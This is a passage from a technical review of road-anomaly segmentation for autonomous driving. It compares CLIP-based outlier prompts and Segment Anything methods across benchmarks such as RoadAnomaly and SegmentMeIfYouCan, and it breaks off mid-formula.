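Text is another way to describe what is normal. If a detector treats "mountain" as another name for terrain, it can accept as normal the mountains that PixOOD flags as anomalies, even if its driving data contains no mountains. Researchers have also used text to name unwanted objects in advance, to label a region after finding it, and to check whether a suspicious region is something ordinary.

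### VL4AD: known classes described in words

In *VL4AD*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2024) started from FC-CLIP, an open-vocabulary segmentation network that joins a CLIP model to a Mask2Former decoder. The CLIP model had been pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs. They kept its image and text encoders frozen and trained only the decoder, finishing with 10,000 steps on Cityscapes.

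As in Mask2Former, each object query produces a mask, but VL4AD classifies the mask by comparing it with text. Each class has a text vector, which CLIP computes from the class name in sentences such as "This is a photo of a small truck". For query i, let vᵢ be its visual vector and tₖ the text vector of class k. The probability of class k is

pᵢₖ = exp(cos(vᵢ, tₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/T),

where cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all K known classes and T is a learned temperature. A small T turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If sᵢ(x) is the value of mask i at pixel x, the anomaly score is

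u(x) = −maxₖ Σᵢ sᵢ(x) · pᵢₖ.

A pixel that clearly belongs to a known class scores about −1. The score moves towards 0 if no mask covers the pixel or if the probability is spread over several classes.

VL4AD computes the class probabilities twice, once from the decoder's features and once from the frozen encoder's. It combines the two in a weighted geometric mean that gives the encoder a weight of 0.4 for known classes. FPR95 on RoadAnomaly was 14.0 with the decoder alone, 33.6 with the encoder alone, and 6.4 with both. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the decoder overfits to Cityscapes, while the frozen features alone capture too little about street scenes.

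Synonyms made a larger difference to AP. Vegetation, for example, also has the names "tree", "trees", "palm tree" and "bushes". For a class with l names, VL4AD replaces cos(vᵢ, tₖ) with the highest similarity to any of them:

max[cos(vᵢ, tₖ¹), …, cos(vᵢ, tₖˡ)].

This raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 72.3 to 86.1 but had no effect on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The names for terrain include "mountain", "snow", "river" and "rock". PixOOD has no simple way to make this kind of correction.

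Poorly chosen prompt words can also harm detection. The word "rider" seemed to match some of the animals in RoadAnomaly, so the researchers replaced it with narrower terms such as "motorcyclist" and "bicyclist". Because they noticed the problem through its effect on the RoadAnomaly score, that score is a slightly favourable estimate of how the method would do on new images.

The last change deals with borders between known classes, where a normal pixel can look anomalous because its probability is split between, say, road and sidewalk. At test time, VL4AD merges the 19 classes into three groups (static background, vehicles and people) and treats the names within a group as synonyms. AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 86.1 to 88.9, and FPR95 fell from 14.4 to 6.4. Even random groupings usually gave a lower FPR95 than no grouping, though VL4AD's grouping did better. The merged groups cannot serve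 as driving labels, so a car would still need the 19-class output.

### How an outlier prompt works

Some anomalies closely resemble a known class. A caravan looks much like a truck, so if "truck" is the closest name available, the softmax gives "truck" nearly all the probability. An outlier prompt adds the name of the unwanted object to the comparison. With Q such names, the sum in the denominator of pᵢₖ runs over K + Q texts, but the maximum in u(x) still covers only the K known classes. Any probability that goes to an outlier name therefore raises the anomaly score.

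In an example with invented similarities, one mask fully covers a caravan. Its similarity is 0.28 to "truck" and 0.20 to "car", and T is 0.01. The probability of truck is

e²⁸ / (e²⁸ + e²⁰) ≈ 0.9997,

so the anomaly score is about −1, as for a perfectly ordinary truck. After the user adds "caravan", with a similarity of 0.30, the probability of truck becomes

e²⁸ / (e²⁸ + e²⁰ + e³⁰) ≈ 0.12.

The anomaly score rises to −0.12, and the detector can flag the caravan without anyone collecting images of caravans or retraining the network.

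By the same arithmetic, an irrelevant prompt does little damage. If the user adds "cow" instead, with a similarity of 0.15, the probability of truck stays at 0.9997. A real truck with a similarity of 0.30 to "truck" and 0.27 to "caravan" keeps a truck probability of about 0.95. The risk is greatest when an outlier name is nearly synonymous with a known class, because a difference of 0.02 in similarity can then reverse the result.

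### The caravans on the Anomaly Track

The table compares VL4AD with UNO. The Fishyscapes scores are for the 100 validation images, so they differ from the UNO test scores given earlier.

| Method | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | Anomaly Track, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 | Obstacle Track, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL4AD | 88.9 / 6.4 | 73.7 / 3.9 | 82.5 / 82.4 / 61.1 | 76.4 / 0.6 / 23.6 |
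| VL4AD with outlier prompts | 92.2 / 5.8 | 73.8 / 4.6 | 92.9 / 3.3 / 65.4 | 78.7 / 0.6 / 24.4 |
| UNO, synthetic patches | 82.4 / 9.2 | 74.5 / 6.9 | 96.1 / 2.3 / 58.9 | 89.0 / 0.6 / 76.3 |
| UNO, real outliers | 88.5 / 7.4 | 81.8 / 1.3 | 96.3 / 2.0 / 62.6 | 93.2 / 0.2 / 77.7 |

On RoadAnomaly, VL4AD without prompts slightly outperformed UNO with real outliers. CLIP's pretraining probably contributed, but so did the synonyms and merged classes, and the decoder's training also used COCO. FC-CLIP without these changes had an AP of 75.9 and an FPR95 of 74.2, so an off-the-shelf open-vocabulary network was not enough to match this result.

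VL4AD's FPR95 of 82.4 on the Anomaly Track is very poor, but its mean F1 there was higher than that of UNO with synthetic patches. Zhong and colleagues inspected the images and found that the network mistook caravans for trucks, which affected about 10% of its predictions. The caravans scored like ordinary trucks, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomaly pixels also flagged most of the normal pixels. Mean F1, which counts objects, was affected much less.

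With outlier prompts, FPR95 fell from 82.4 to 3.3 and AP rose from 82.5 to 92.9. The 15 prompts were mostly animals, plus "carriage", "trailer", "caravan" and "tractor". The researchers took these names from the dataset's filenames, which describe the objects in the images. They argue that in real use, safety experts and accident statistics could supply such a list. The prompted result therefore shows how well VL4AD rejects objects whose names its user already knows, while the unprompted score is a better measure of how it handles unexpected objects.

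### Which objects benefit from a prompt

Zhong and colleagues tested this directly on RoadAnomaly. For each of five prompts, they split the images into those that show the object it names and those that show only other anomalies. The arrows show the change from using no prompt to using only that prompt.

| Prompt | Images with the object, AP | Images with the object, FPR95 | Other images, AP | Other images, FPR95 |
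|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 94.8 → 97.1 | 3.6 → 3.1 | 72.7 → 71.5 | 7.9 → 7.6 |
| cone | 62.6 → 69.1 | 9.1 → 5.6 | 90.2 → 90.7 | 5.2 → 5.9 |
| boulder | 89.0 → 89.0 | 14.7 → 12.5 | 89.9 → 90.3 | 4.0 → 4.6 |
| cardboard | 82.7 → 89.0 | 10.8 → 3.0 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| tyre | 7.4 → 18.0 | 67.2 → 3.8 | 90.7 → 91.2 | 5.2 → 5.2 |

Prompts generally improved detection of the objects they named. Scores on the other images changed by about one point, which was not statistically significant. "Boulder" had the weakest effect on AP, perhaps because "rock" is already on the list of terrain names.

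Without a prompt, VL4AD's AP was 94.8 on images with animals but 72.7 on the rest, so animals account for much of its strong result on this set. Tyres were by far the hardest of the five objects. Their AP was only 18.0 even with a prompt, although the prompt greatly reduced the false alarms that came with detecting them.

A prompt list does not have to match the test set exactly. With names from the COCO objects that RbA uses for outlier exposure, including "banana", "pizza" and "toilet", AP was 91.8, almost the same as with the tailored list. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the two lists, since the COCO names also included "cow", "zebra" and "bear". The single word "animal" gave 91.7.

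Prompts also reduced false alarms on ordinary streets. At the threshold that catches 90% of the anomaly pixels in RoadAnomaly, VL4AD wrongly flagged about 2% of Cityscapes pixels without prompts and about 0.5% with them. At the corresponding threshold for Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it wrongly flagged 3% with or without prompts. The prompts in that test came from RoadAnomaly and did not fit the small objects on the road.

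### Small obstacles

VL4AD did poorly on the Obstacle Track, with an AP of 76.4 and a mean F1 of 23.6. UNO with synthetic patches had the same FPR95, but on average 19% of a region flagged by VL4AD lay on a true obstacle, compared with 75% for UNO.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the cause is CLIP's training on photographs in which the main object fills much of the image. They tested this by cropping the area around an obstacle and giving the network only that crop. The contrast between obstacle and road became much stronger, without many more false alarms. The frozen encoder can apparently represent many of these objects once they are large enough in the image. However, they used the true labels to place the crop, whereas a car would first have to find the obstacle.

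### Larger word lists

To avoid choosing outlier names by hand, Song and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation*, drew 10,000 random words from WordNet, a lexical database. Using CLIP's text encoder, they kept words among the 5% least similar to the known classes, sorted them into 50 groups by distance and learned a prompt for each group. They also pasted COCO objects into Cityscapes during training and added random noise to the objects' features to make them more varied.

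On RoadAnomaly, the method reached an AP of 81.6 and an FPR95 of 8.0, which is worse than VL4AD without outlier prompts. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it reached an AP of 69.7 and an FPR95 of 15.0. The smaller CLIP encoder may explain part of the gap. The choice of words may matter too, since VL4AD gained most from "caravan", a word close to a known class, whereas Song and Lee selected words far from all known classes.

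They also report an AP of 93.9 on the Anomaly Track, but it is hard to rank because their table mixes results from different image sets. Mask2Anomaly's 88.7 was measured against the private test labels, while the 88.6 for RPL, a detector trained with outlier exposure, is for the 10 public validation images.

A simpler option is to treat every object on a long list as an anomaly. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) does this with the 19 known classes and 150 selected names from COCO-Stuff, an extension of COCO that also covers background materials. The method does not use the COCO-Stuff pixel labels. The paper describes the method's predictions as more stable in cluttered scenes than those of S2M, a detector that uses Segment Anything and often flags known objects as anomalies in such scenes.

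### Clipomaly: finding a region and naming it

In *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025) determine the outlier name from the image. They describe their method, Clipomaly, as the first CLIP-based method for anomaly segmentation in driving, but VL4AD appeared a year earlier.

Clipomaly uses CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmentation network built on CLIP and fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The first step compares the features at each pixel with the names of the 19 known classes and turns the similarities into shares p₁ to p₁₉. It then computes the entropy

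H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

which is low when one class dominates and high when the shares are similar. With three classes and invented shares, a road pixel with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. A cow pixel with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.

The method rescales the entropy within each image to a range from 0 to 1. It takes the most certain 10% of pixels as examples of known regions and the most uncertain 10% as examples of unknown ones. A standard algorithm called graph cut then divides the image into known and unknown regions, placing the boundary where neighbouring pixels differ most. The method therefore doesn't need a fixed threshold.

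Clipomaly next chooses a name from a list of candidates. In one version, a separate model, the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), lists the objects it recognises in the image. The lighter version searches a large dictionary for the words closest to CLIP's vector for the whole image. Clipomaly compares each candidate with the known classes and marks the pixels where the candidate is the best match. The dictionary version picks the candidate whose pixels overlap most with the region from the graph cut. The RAM version gave better results when it skipped this overlap test and ranked candidates by average similarity within their marked pixels.

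Finally, CAT-Seg segments the image again with the new name added to the 19 known ones, and every pixel it assigns to the new name counts as anomalous. This step has the same effect as an outlier prompt, but nobody has to write the prompt in advance. The best-scoring version depends heavily on the tagger recognising the object, since the graph cut has little influence on the choice of name.

On RoadAnomaly, Clipomaly reached an AP of 84.7 and an FPR95 of 14.9 with the tagger, and 76.5 and 27.4 with a WordNet dictionary. VL4AD without prompts did better, at 88.9 and 6.4. On the Anomaly Track, Clipomaly with the tagger scored 92.2 and 8.8, far ahead of VL4AD without prompts and almost level in AP with the VL4AD version that used names from the filenames. UNO with synthetic patches still leads both methods there. The Clipomaly paper gives no results for the Obstacle Track, where VL4AD was weakest.

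Much of the remaining error comes from the first step. Replacing the graph-cut region with the true outline of the anomaly raised the dictionary version's mean overlap with the true labels on RoadAnomaly from 53.0 to 59.3. Adding several names per image helped with some images, such as one of a donkey carrying hay, but in an image of a fox the method also flagged a puddle.

To evaluate the names, Reichard and colleagues labelled the anomalies in RoadAnomaly by hand and measured how close the generated names were in meaning to these labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The tagger scored 0.69, and the two dictionaries scored 0.50 and 0.44. Because the scores measure similarity rather than the share of correct names, a dictionary loses points for "Indian elephant" where the label is "elephant", although the answer is useful.

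The paper argues that false alarms matter less in its method because a wrongly flagged region still gets a meaningful name. That would help only if the car's planner used the name, for example to ignore a puddle. The method also has a more basic weakness, similar to one in PROWL, because it counts the most uncertain 10% of pixels as unknown even on an empty road. There is some reassuring evidence, since adding the anomaly step lowered accuracy on the known classes of Cityscapes only from 69.8 to 69.6, though on BDD-Anomaly, another driving dataset, accuracy fell from 64.2 to 62.4.

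### One baseline with three scores

Whether Clipomaly's dictionary version beats earlier work depends on which score one uses for Maskomaly. *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) detects anomalies using the masks of a Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes, without further training. One part of the method gives a high score to pixels that fit no known class. The other part uses a few object queries whose masks often happen to cover anomalies. The researchers identified these queries on the 10 public images of the Anomaly Track.

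Maskomaly's AP on RoadAnomaly was 70.9 with the settings fixed in advance. The researchers also reported an AP of 80.8 for an "optimal" version, which uses the number of queries that worked best on RoadAnomaly itself. That score shows what the method could achieve with ideal tuning, but it is not a fair test result.

Later papers quote different scores for Maskomaly. Zhong and colleagues compare VL4AD with the tuned score of 80.8, while Reichard and colleagues compare Clipomaly with the fixed score of 70.9. Yan and Elger (2026) reran Maskomaly in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* and got 73.2. Clipomaly's dictionary version scores 76.5, which is above the fixed and rerun scores but below the tuned one. Without prompts, VL4AD leads the tuned score by 8 points and the fixed score by 18.

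Ackermann and Sakaridis also point out that 30 of the 60 images in RoadAnomaly belong to the Anomaly Track test set. Good results on both sets are therefore not independent confirmations, and tuning on RoadAnomaly can affect the Anomaly Track score.

### CLIP as a filter for false alarms

Text can also support an existing detector. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-Anomaly, a method meant to stop Mask2Anomaly from flagging unusual-looking sky and trees. It trains an additional module to align Mask2Anomaly's features with CLIP's text vectors for the 19 known classes. It also learns vectors to replace the words around each class name in the prompt. Training includes COCO outliers, so the method's information about unknown objects does not come from text alone.

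At test time, VL-Anomaly combines three scores for each known class k:

S = 1 − maxₖ (0.7·S_conf + 0.2·S_text + 0.1·S_img).

S_conf is Mask2Anomaly's confidence in the class, S_text is the similarity between the pixel's aligned features and the class text, and S_img is CLIP's similarity between the whole image and that text.

Text similarity can separate pixels that the original detector ranks equally. In an invented example, a strangely lit tree and a cow both match vegetation best, with a confidence of 0.40. Confidence alone gives both an anomaly score of 0.60. If the text similarity is 0.80 for the tree and 0.20 for the cow, and the image similarity is 0.20, the tree's score falls to 0.54 and the cow's rises to 0.66. The image term cannot separate two pixels with the same best class because it has one value for the entire image. In tests on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the image term lowered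 FPR95 from 9.2 to 8.4, left AP about the same and slowed the system from 7.9 to 6.7 images per second.

| Test set | Mask2Anomaly as rerun by He and colleagues, AP / FPR95 | VL-Anomaly, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 79.7 / 13.2 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| Anomaly Track | 88.7 / 14.6 | 95.1 / 3.5 |
| Obstacle Track | 93.3 / 0.2 | 91.0 / 0.6 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 46.0 / 4.4 | 69.5 / 8.4 |

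The gain on the Anomaly Track is to be expected from a filter for scenery. Results hardly changed on RoadAnomaly, and both measures got worse on the Obstacle Track. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP rose by 23.5 points but FPR95 nearly doubled, which is odd for a method meant to remove false alarms.

The large gain in AP may be due to the baseline, because He and colleagues left out one of Mask2Anomaly's training stages when they reran it. For the same validation images, Yan and Elger list Mask2Anomaly with an AP of 69.4 and an FPR95 of 9.5, almost exactly VL-Anomaly's result. Compared with that stronger baseline, text adds almost nothing on this set. He and colleagues also acknowledge adjusting the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 by hand on several datasets.

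Yan and Elger use CLIP more selectively. They start from Maskomaly and use a Mask2Former object query that consistently marks the road. Their method fills in the outline of this road area and looks for gaps, which are places inside the outline that the network did not label as road. It crops each gap from the image and uses CLIP to compare the crop with descriptions of the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one description gets a probability above 0.8, the method treats the gap as normal. Otherwise, it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

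The crop should help with the small objects that VL4AD handles poorly, since CLIP receives an enlarged view of each candidate, located using the road outline instead of the true labels. In an optional version, the researchers add general outlier prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road". Like "caravan" in VL4AD, these prompts draw probability away from the known classes, but they do not name a particular object.

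| Test set | Maskomaly rerun, AP / FPR95 | Road outline and CLIP, AP / FPR95 | With general prompts, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 17.2 / 35.7 | 67.4 / 11.2 | 75.0 / 11.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | 73.2 / 28.9 | 75.3 / 28.9 | 75.6 / 28.9 |
| Anomaly Track, 10 public images | 94.1 / 2.8 | 92.8 / 2.9 | 92.9 / 2.9 |
| Obstacle Track, 30 public images | 88.5 / 2.8 | 93.2 / 0.4 | 93.2 / 0.4 |

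The improvement on Fishyscapes Lost and Found is very large, and the final AP slightly exceeds VL4AD's 73.8. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from CLIP, because the researchers did not test the road outline without the CLIP check, and a gap in the road is already strong evidence of an obstacle. Only the increase from 67.4 to 75.0 is clearly due to text, since the general prompts act only through CLIP. These prompts made almost no difference on the other three sets.

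The method helps little away from the road surface. A large animal that interrupts the road's outline may not leave an enclosed gap, which could explain the small gain on RoadAnomaly. The CLIP check can also dismiss real anomalies. With the similarities from the caravan example, CLIP would classify a crop of a caravan as a truck with a probability near 1, and the method would treat it as normal.

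### OoDDINO: boxes from a text-conditioned detector

*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also builds on a model that takes text, Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a prompt. (Despite the name, Grounding DINO is not based on DINOv2.) OoDDINO combines these boxes with pixel scores from an existing anomaly detector, either RPL or RbA. The paper does not list the prompts, so readers cannot tell whether they name particular objects.

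Adding the text-conditioned detector by itself made the results worse. Liu and colleagues treated every pixel outside Grounding DINO's boxes as normal, so any object the detector missed was lost regardless of its pixel scores. RPL's AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 71.6 to 63.3, and its FPR95 rose from 17.7 to 28.5. They attribute this to missed and false detections.

The full system adds two components, both trained on synthetic anomaly images. One gives Grounding DINO three maps from a segmentation network, including one of where the network is uncertain. The other learns separate thresholds for pixels inside and outside the boxes. With both components, the system reached an AP on RoadAnomaly of 87.1 when combined with RPL and 95.2 when combined with RbA, compared with 85.4 for RbA alone.

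OoDDINO's strongest results are on the Obstacle Track, where combining it with RbA raised mean F1 from 60.9 to 89.9, above UNO's 77.7. On the Anomaly Track, the same combination raised mean F1 from 46.8 to 54.9 but lowered AP from 90.9 to 85.6. These results are good evidence for combining object boxes with pixel scores, but much weaker evidence for text prompts, because the gains appeared only after training on synthetic anomalies.

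### A multimodal language model

By 2026 researchers were also testing models that combine image understanding with a full language model. In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5 on images from the Anomaly Track but changed the task. They argue that a car needs more than the label "unknown" or a name such as "mattress" to decide how to act. Their system rates every pixel for drivability and for vulnerability (how serious a collision would be). The vulnerability scale runs from 0 for nothing to hit, through light obstacles, heavy structures and vehicles, to 4 for unprotected people and animals.

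VOLA passes the image through Qwen3.5 once, without generating text, and takes the model's internal vectors for squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A small decoder turns these vectors into detailed maps. The training data was 3,752 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator.

VOLA rated the vulnerability of real anomalies with a mean recall of 69.4%, compared with 57.1% for the best vision-only network trained on the same ratings and 53.9% for the best existing vision-language segmenter tested with text prompts. VOLA outperformed the vision-only networks mainly on unfamiliar objects, and the two were about equal on familiar categories.

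These figures cannot be compared with AP or FPR95. They cover only the anomaly pixels, so false alarms elsewhere in the images do not count. The task is also easier in one respect, because the system does not have to recognise a deer as unknown or name it, as long as it gives the deer the same rating as a pedestrian.

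## Benchmark tests of Segment Anything

Pixel-level detectors often find an anomaly without outlining it well. In the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA has the highest AP on the Obstacle Track, but its mean F1 is only 57.4. Thresholding pixel scores tends to break an object into fragments and leave stray patches around it. Segment Anything (SAM) produces whole outlines and doesn't need a class for the object, which is useful when nobody can list the unknown objects in advance.

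Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues (2023), in *UGainS*, found that SAM alone reveals little about which objects are anomalies. They prompted SAM with one point at the centre of each true anomaly in the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images and used SAM's own confidence as the anomaly score. AP was only 8.4 and FPR95 was 100, even though the prompts marked every anomaly. SAM's confidence estimates how good an outline is, and any object can have a good outline. When the researchers scored each mask by its average RbA score instead, AP rose to 70.5.

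A working system therefore needs something to choose the prompts and something to judge the masks. An existing anomaly detector can do both.

### Prompts from an anomaly detector

UGainS keeps the pixels with high RbA scores and picks 50 of them by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the pixel farthest from those already chosen. The points are more spread out than under random sampling, so small objects are more likely to contain one. SAM turns each point into a mask, and every pixel in the mask gets the mask's average RbA score. If 700 of a tyre's 1,000 pixels score −0.1 and the other 300, which look like asphalt, score −0.7, the whole tyre gets −0.28. UGainS then removes duplicate masks and adds the mask scores to the original pixel scores.

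| Method | Outliers in training | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, rerun | none | 59.5 / 11.3 | 74.8 / 17.8 |
| UGainS | none | 70.9 / 10.4 | 81.3 / 11.6 |
| RbA, rerun | COCO objects | 75.6 / 7.5 | 87.1 / 12.1 |
| UGainS | COCO objects | 80.1 / 6.6 | 89.0 / 10.4 |

On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, SAM raised AP by 11 points without outliers in training and by 4.5 points with them. The 4.5-point gain is relative to a rerun of RbA that used all of COCO instead of 300 images. Relative to the 70.8 AP in the original RbA paper, the gain would look twice as large, but about half of it would come from the rerun.

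SAM did not make a poor detector usable. When maximum softmax supplied the prompts, AP rose only from 4.6 to 10.3. Nekrasov and colleagues tried four detectors besides RbA, and FPR95 got worse with each.

The 50 points landed on only 72% of the anomalous objects, leaving the rest without a prompt. Using 300 points lowered AP to 78.6 because the extra masks included more false alarms. Most of the missed objects barely affect the pixel scores. The validation images contain 188 objects, and a detector that found only the 25 largest would have a pixel AP of 69. The researchers therefore also calculated an instance AP, which weights every object equally. UGainS scored 29.8, and SAM with a perfectly placed point for each object scored 49.9.

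The second figure shows that SAM often outlines small objects imprecisely even when it locates them correctly. The original paper, *Segment Anything* (2023), lists related weaknesses, including missing fine structures and adding small disconnected pieces that do not exist.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) prompted SAM with boxes instead of points in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*. A point taken from a noisy anomaly map may fall on the edge of an object or beside it, while a roughly correct box still indicates the object's extent. Their method, S2M ("score to mask"), feeds the anomaly map from the detector RPL into an object detector trained to draw boxes around anomalies. To train this object detector, they pasted COCO objects into Cityscapes scenes and used the smallest rectangle around each object as the target box. At test time, S2M gives SAM the boxes and the original image,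 then combines the resulting masks.

The next table compares the two on validation images. IoU is the area shared by the flagged and true regions, divided by the area they cover together. RPL's IoU is for the threshold that worked best on each set.

| Validation set | RPL, IoU / mean F1 | S2M, IoU / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 15.8 / 3.9 | 30.5 / 35.3 |
| RoadAnomaly | 51.0 / 24.6 | 58.5 / 61.7 |
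| Anomaly Track, public images | 68.8 / 31.6 | 77.5 / 60.4 |
| Obstacle Track, public images | 28.7 / 5.7 | 67.6 / 65.0 |

The IoU gains are good evidence that the outlines improved. The mean F1 gains are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues averaged F1 over all possible thresholds, whereas the benchmark's procedure uses one good threshold. RPL works well only within a narrow range of thresholds, so averaging over all of them greatly lowers its score. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists RPL's mean F1 under the benchmark's procedure as 56.7 on the Obstacle Track, about ten times the 5.7 in the table. The narrow range is still a practical problem, since a car's designers have to fix a threshold before they know what the car will encounter.

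Pixel scores improved less consistently. On the public Anomaly Track images, AP rose from 88.6 to 91.9 and FPR95 fell from 7.2 to 1.0. On the public Obstacle Track images, FPR95 fell from 0.09 to 0.02, but AP also fell, from 96.9 to 91.7.

S2M's performance depends far more on the anomaly map than on SAM. Replacing the smallest version of SAM with the largest changed IoU by less than one point on the two Fishyscapes sets. Replacing RPL with the weaker detector PEBAL lowered IoU on the obstacle images from 67.6 to 40.8. S2M failed completely on some images with tiny, translucent objects. RPL's map contained almost no trace of them, so S2M drew no box to prompt SAM.

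### Outlining everything, then classifying each segment

*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) removes the anomaly detector. The method prompts SAM with an evenly spaced grid of points over the whole image and discards poor masks, duplicates and masks outside the road area. It then classifies each remaining segment as obstacle or free road.

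The decision uses a vector of 2,048 numbers from SAM's mask decoder, which combines information about the image and the prompt. The method compares this vector with 10,000 reference vectors from obstacles and 10,000 from free road. It finds the five most similar vectors in each group, averages their cosine similarities and calculates

r = s_obstacle / s_free.

A segment counts as an obstacle if r, its similarity to obstacles divided by its similarity to road, is at least 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, a cardboard box with similarities of 0.84 to obstacles and 0.70 to road has a ratio of 1.2, so it counts as an obstacle. A patch of asphalt with similarities of 0.66 and 0.88 has a ratio of 0.75, so the method ignores it.

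The ratio is a simple substitute for the likelihood ratio p(x | obstacle) / p(x | free road). UEM applies a likelihood ratio to single pixels. PixOOD relies on the same statistical principle but assumes a very wide distribution for unknown objects, while Shoeb and colleagues estimate that distribution from examples. They argue that the examples do not have to cover every obstacle, since a new object only has to resemble them more than it resembles road. However, the examples are real road obstacles from a company's internal recordings, so the method is a form of outlier exposure, and outsiders cannot check how closely the examples match the test objects.

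The survey lists these results:

| Method | Obstacle Track, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio on SAM segments | 92.0 / 0.2 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 100 / 72.6 |
| UNO, real outliers | 93.2 / 0.2 / 77.7 | not reported |
| RbA, COCO objects | 95.1 / 0.1 / 57.4 | 79.3 / 22.6 / 59.3 |
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | 88.9 / 0.3 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |

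The SAM method's mean F1 of 78.4 is the best in the survey for the Obstacle Track, although UNO is less than one point behind and OoDDINO has since reported 89.9. The SAM method's advantage over UNO is cleaner detections with fewer false regions. On average, 82% of a region it flagged lay on a true obstacle, compared with 72% for UNO. It did not find more of each obstacle, and UNO's regions matched the true objects better overall, with an average overlap of 71% compared with 63% for the SAM method.

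On LostAndFound-NoKnown, 96% of an average flagged region lay on a true obstacle, yet FPR95 was 100. FPR95 can be this high because it is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomaly pixels, however low that threshold has to be. Suppose an image has 1,000 obstacle pixels and 100,000 road pixels, and SAM segments only 940 of the obstacle pixels. The method treats everything without a segment as road, so the other 60 obstacle pixels have the same lowest score as the road. Any threshold above that score catches at most 94% of the obstacle pixels, and lowering it to reach 95% also flags all 100,000 road pixels.

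A score of 100 therefore means that no useful threshold reaches 95%, not that the method covers the road with false alarms in normal use. The paper leaves this score blank for the same reason, stating that more than 5% of the obstacles have no segment of their own. Strictly, the score implies that more than 5% of the obstacle *pixels* are missing. The share of missed objects is probably higher, since they are mostly small.

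Shoeb and colleagues attribute the misses to the grid, because a small object can lie between two points. They consider adding prompts only where a segmentation network is uncertain, but this would still miss objects that the network confidently labels as road.

UGainS had the same problem before its last step. With mask scores alone, its FPR95 was 99.5. Adding back RbA's pixel scores lowered it to 6.6, because objects without a mask could again score higher than the road. This is a useful safeguard, but it only helps when RbA detects the object.

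### Training SAM on anomalies

The methods above leave SAM's weights unchanged. Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned SAM for anomaly detection. They wanted their method to cover the whole object, which they call "objectiveness", and to ignore unusual things that do not matter for driving, such as distant buildings.

Their method blends RbA's anomaly map into SAM's image features and builds a prompt from two versions of the map, the full one and one limited to the road. The researchers trained it on Cityscapes scenes with pasted COCO objects, using low-rank adaptation, which adds a small number of trainable weights to SAM's mask decoder. Finally, the method merges SAM's output with the original anomaly map.

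| Test set | RbA, AP / FPR95 | RbA map as prompt for unmodified SAM, AP / FPR95 | Full method, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 85.4 / 6.9 | 85.9 / 6.7 | 92.5 / 4.0 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 70.8 / 6.3 | 70.5 / 7.3 | 76.1 / 3.5 |

Prompting the unmodified SAM with the anomaly map made almost no difference. Fine-tuning the decoder with the same prompt raised AP to 92.3 on RoadAnomaly and 73.0 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Most of the improvement came from training on pasted anomalies, so the result is weaker evidence for what SAM learned in pretraining. UGainS improved with an unmodified SAM, perhaps because prompting with separate points and averaging scores is a better way to use SAM than prompting with a whole map.

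Road context contributed less. Adding the road-limited map to the prompt raised AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 73.0 to 74.9 and had almost no effect on RoadAnomaly. This may be partly due to how the method builds the map. An obstacle leaves a hole in the road mask, and multiplying the anomaly map by the mask sets the scores inside the hole to zero. The paper describes filling such holes by shrinking the mask and then expanding it, but that order normally removes isolated specks and leaves holes open. The prompt also includes the full anomaly map, which may compensate for the lost scores.

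On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the method raised RbA's mean F1 from 46.8 to 61.5 on the Anomaly Track and from 60.1 to 69.6 on the Obstacle Track. The first result is close to UNO's 62.6, but the second is well below UNO's 77.7. The paper also reports APs of 96.4 and 98.3 for the two tracks. The other detectors' scores in those columns match results on the small public validation sets, so these APs should not be compared with results from the benchmark server.

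### SAM 2 and the road as a prompt

Varghese and colleagues avoid the need for an anomaly prompt altogether. An unknown object has no known identity or fixed position, but the road almost always fills the lower middle of a forward-facing camera's image. They therefore prompt SAM 2, the 2024 successor to SAM, to outline the road. If ℓ is SAM 2's raw score for road at a pixel, the anomaly score is

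s = 1 − σ(ℓ),

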